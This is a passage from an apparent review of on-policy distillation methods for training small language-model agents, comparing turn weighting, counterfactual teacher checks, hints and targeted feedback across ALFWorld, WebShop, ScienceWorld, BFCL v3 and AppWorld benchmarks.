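where nₜ is the number of tokens in the turn, N the number in the attempt, T the number of turns, and α rises from 0 to 1 during training. In an attempt of ten turns and 1,000 tokens, a final turn of 40 tokens goes from 4% of the weight to 10%. The method also cuts attempts short, at a depth that should still let at least 80% of successful ones finish.

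For a 1.7B student in ALFWorld, these changes raised the success rate from 83.0% to 86.3% and cut training time from 4.4 hours to 1.9. Shorter attempts alone gave almost all of the time savings but did not improve the success rate, while the new weights alone raised it to 85.1%. The reported error bars come from successive checkpoints of the same run, so they do not measure variation between runs.

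### Checking whether a correction helps the student

TurnOPD balances the turns without measuring which of them affected the result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, tested the effect of individual turns directly in WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulator of science experiments. They restored situations from a 1.7B student's attempts, took either the student's action or the teacher's, and let the student continue from there. Where the two models disagreed most, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. In another test, 20.6% of these large disagreements led to a situation from which the teacher could often finish the task but the student rarely could.

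Comparing the two continuations is credit assignment. It estimates

Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, student's action)

where Q is the chance of success if the student makes all the later decisions. A teacher's token scores instead assume the teacher's own skill in later turns.

Zhang and colleagues use this comparison in training. They run one pair of continuations at a turn where disagreement is large and has just jumped, and increase the teacher's influence there only if the teacher's action changes failure to success. In WebShop, this raised the student's success rate to 45.7%, from 28.0% with ordinary teacher scoring. Increasing the teacher's influence at such turns without the check gave 35.0%, and checking randomly chosen turns gave 37.7%. The result is an average over three training runs, and each training step took about 1.5 times as long.

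The evidence from ScienceWorld is weaker. Success rose from 13.0% to 16.6%, but the method also gives less weight to turns with large disagreements, and without the check this reweighting cut success to 3.8%. Some of the check's benefit therefore came from offsetting the harm done by the reweighting.

*Dense Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes LENS-OPD, which tests a one-sentence hint instead of a substitute action. The student continues from the same point with and without the hint for three turns. In 286 such tests, 37% of hints brought no gain, and the turn with the largest disagreement was the most useful one in only a third of attempts. When a hint helps, the student learns to act the same way without seeing it. LENS-OPD also starts with short attempts and lengthens them as the student's choices approach the teacher's.

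LENS-OPD assigns credit to a continuation according to the probability the teacher gives it, not whether the task succeeds, and this credit extends only three turns ahead. Over five runs, it raised a 1.7B student's success rate in ALFWorld from 36.4% to 47.9%. In ScienceWorld, the success rate rose from 14.3% to 16.9%, but the average task score, which includes partial progress, fell from 42.1 to 35.8.

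### Finding the mistake after the attempt

In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model itself reads a complete failed attempt, picks up to three actions that contributed to the failure, and writes advice on each. A copy of the model that sees the advice then provides target probabilities for only those actions. The table compares this with other ways to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AppWorld and on BFCL v3, which requires correct function calls over several turns.

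| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Copying successful runs by GPT-5.4-mini | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback applied to the whole failed attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Feedback after every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Targeted feedback, first mistake only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Targeted feedback, up to three mistakes | 41.9% | 18.5% |

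Targeting added about 10 points to the best alternative on BFCL v3 and 9 on AppWorld. On BFCL v3, giving the model advice just before the mistake raised its success rate by 8.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the same advice at the start of a new attempt. Only 37% of the selected mistakes fell in the first three turns.

All these methods started from the same model, so the trial does not show what targeted feedback would add after copying. The copying baseline may also be weak. It gained less than a point on AppWorld, whereas a different 4B model gained 22 points there in the trial by Kopiczko and colleagues.

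*Beyond Timestamps* also uses a teacher to assign credit. It uses the teacher's scores only to divide the outcome reward among groups of consecutive turns, where each group serves one decision, and it doesn't train the agent to imitate the teacher. In ALFWorld, a 7B model reached 89.1% with this method and 81.2% when every token received equal credit.

### The same student with different results

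Three of these studies trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary teacher scoring and with their own method. The success rates with both methods show how much the results depend on the set-up.

| Task | Zhou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 83.0% → 86.3% | 36.4% → 47.9% | 20.1% → 24.2% |
| WebShop | 81.7% → 82.8% | 9.6% → 14.4% | 28.0% → 45.7% |

The ordinary method's scores differed between studies by more than any new method improved on them. Zhou and colleagues used an 8B teacher trained by reward on each task, which scored 91% in ALFWorld. The other two studies used a 32B teacher that wasn't trained this way. The variation is consistent with the earlier finding that a teacher's training on outcomes matters more than its size. But the same 32B model scored 19% in WebShop in one study and 48% in the other, so their tests must have differed.

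The researchers who designed each method also ran the baselines it was compared with. Most of the students had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and simulated homes and shops offer far fewer possible actions than a real software project. The results are stronger evidence that weighting all turns equally wastes supervision than that any particular way of choosing turns is best.

### Tasks longer than those in training

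None of these studies compares copying with reward on tasks that need more steps than the training tasks did. Two tests raised an agent's turn or token limit, but they used the same tasks rather than longer ones. Long-MDR's agent scored 35.7% on BrowseComp-V³ with a limit of 50 turns and 42.3% with 75, but it had already trained with 75. DeepSWE gained at most 2 points when Together AI raised its limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000.

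The arithmetic experiment by Puduppully and colleagues tested problems longer than those in training, but it did not compare copying with reward. A direct test for agents would train one student by copying and another by reward, both on tasks of up to 25 turns, then evaluate both on tasks that need at least 50 turns.
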